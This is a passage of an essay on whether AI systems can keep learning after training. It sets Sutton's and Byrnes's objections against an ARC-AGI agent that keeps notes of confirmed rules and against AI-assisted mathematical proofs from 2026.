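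Sutton objects that language models don't learn from what happens to them after training ends. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one answer, an agent whose network gets no training on the games it has to play. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any programs worth reusing. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor. An agent like this could also write itself a warning after losing to a trick, which KataGo could not do.

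Sutton could reply that having notes on a task is not the same as having the skill to do it. The humanoid robots in the November test had notes from five practice attempts and still couldn't load the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the games also falls by about 30 points when it has to rely on notes alone, which suggests that its notes fail to capture a good deal of what it learns.

Steven Byrnes, one of the critics who disputed Cannell's energy calculations, thinks that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered, and that language models will stall before they match its abilities. His main evidence is that people invented language, mathematics and science without textbooks to learn from, whereas language models get most of their ability by imitating people who had already done so.

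The proofs of 2026 weaken this argument. The strange code in the Unique Games proof was new to the experts, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed from ideas that Claude had helped to develop. AI systems have also started to build on one another's results. But these systems started from centuries of human mathematics, and nobody has tested whether a large group of AI agents working in isolation for years would found a new science.

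If Byrnes is right, a machine that surpassed people at everything would have to learn much as a brain does, though it could still be faster and have a better memory. That would favour universal learning, and it would mean that evolution had produced a method engineers would want to copy. ARC-AGI-4 may soon test one part of this claim. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation hopes to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea instead of applying a known one.
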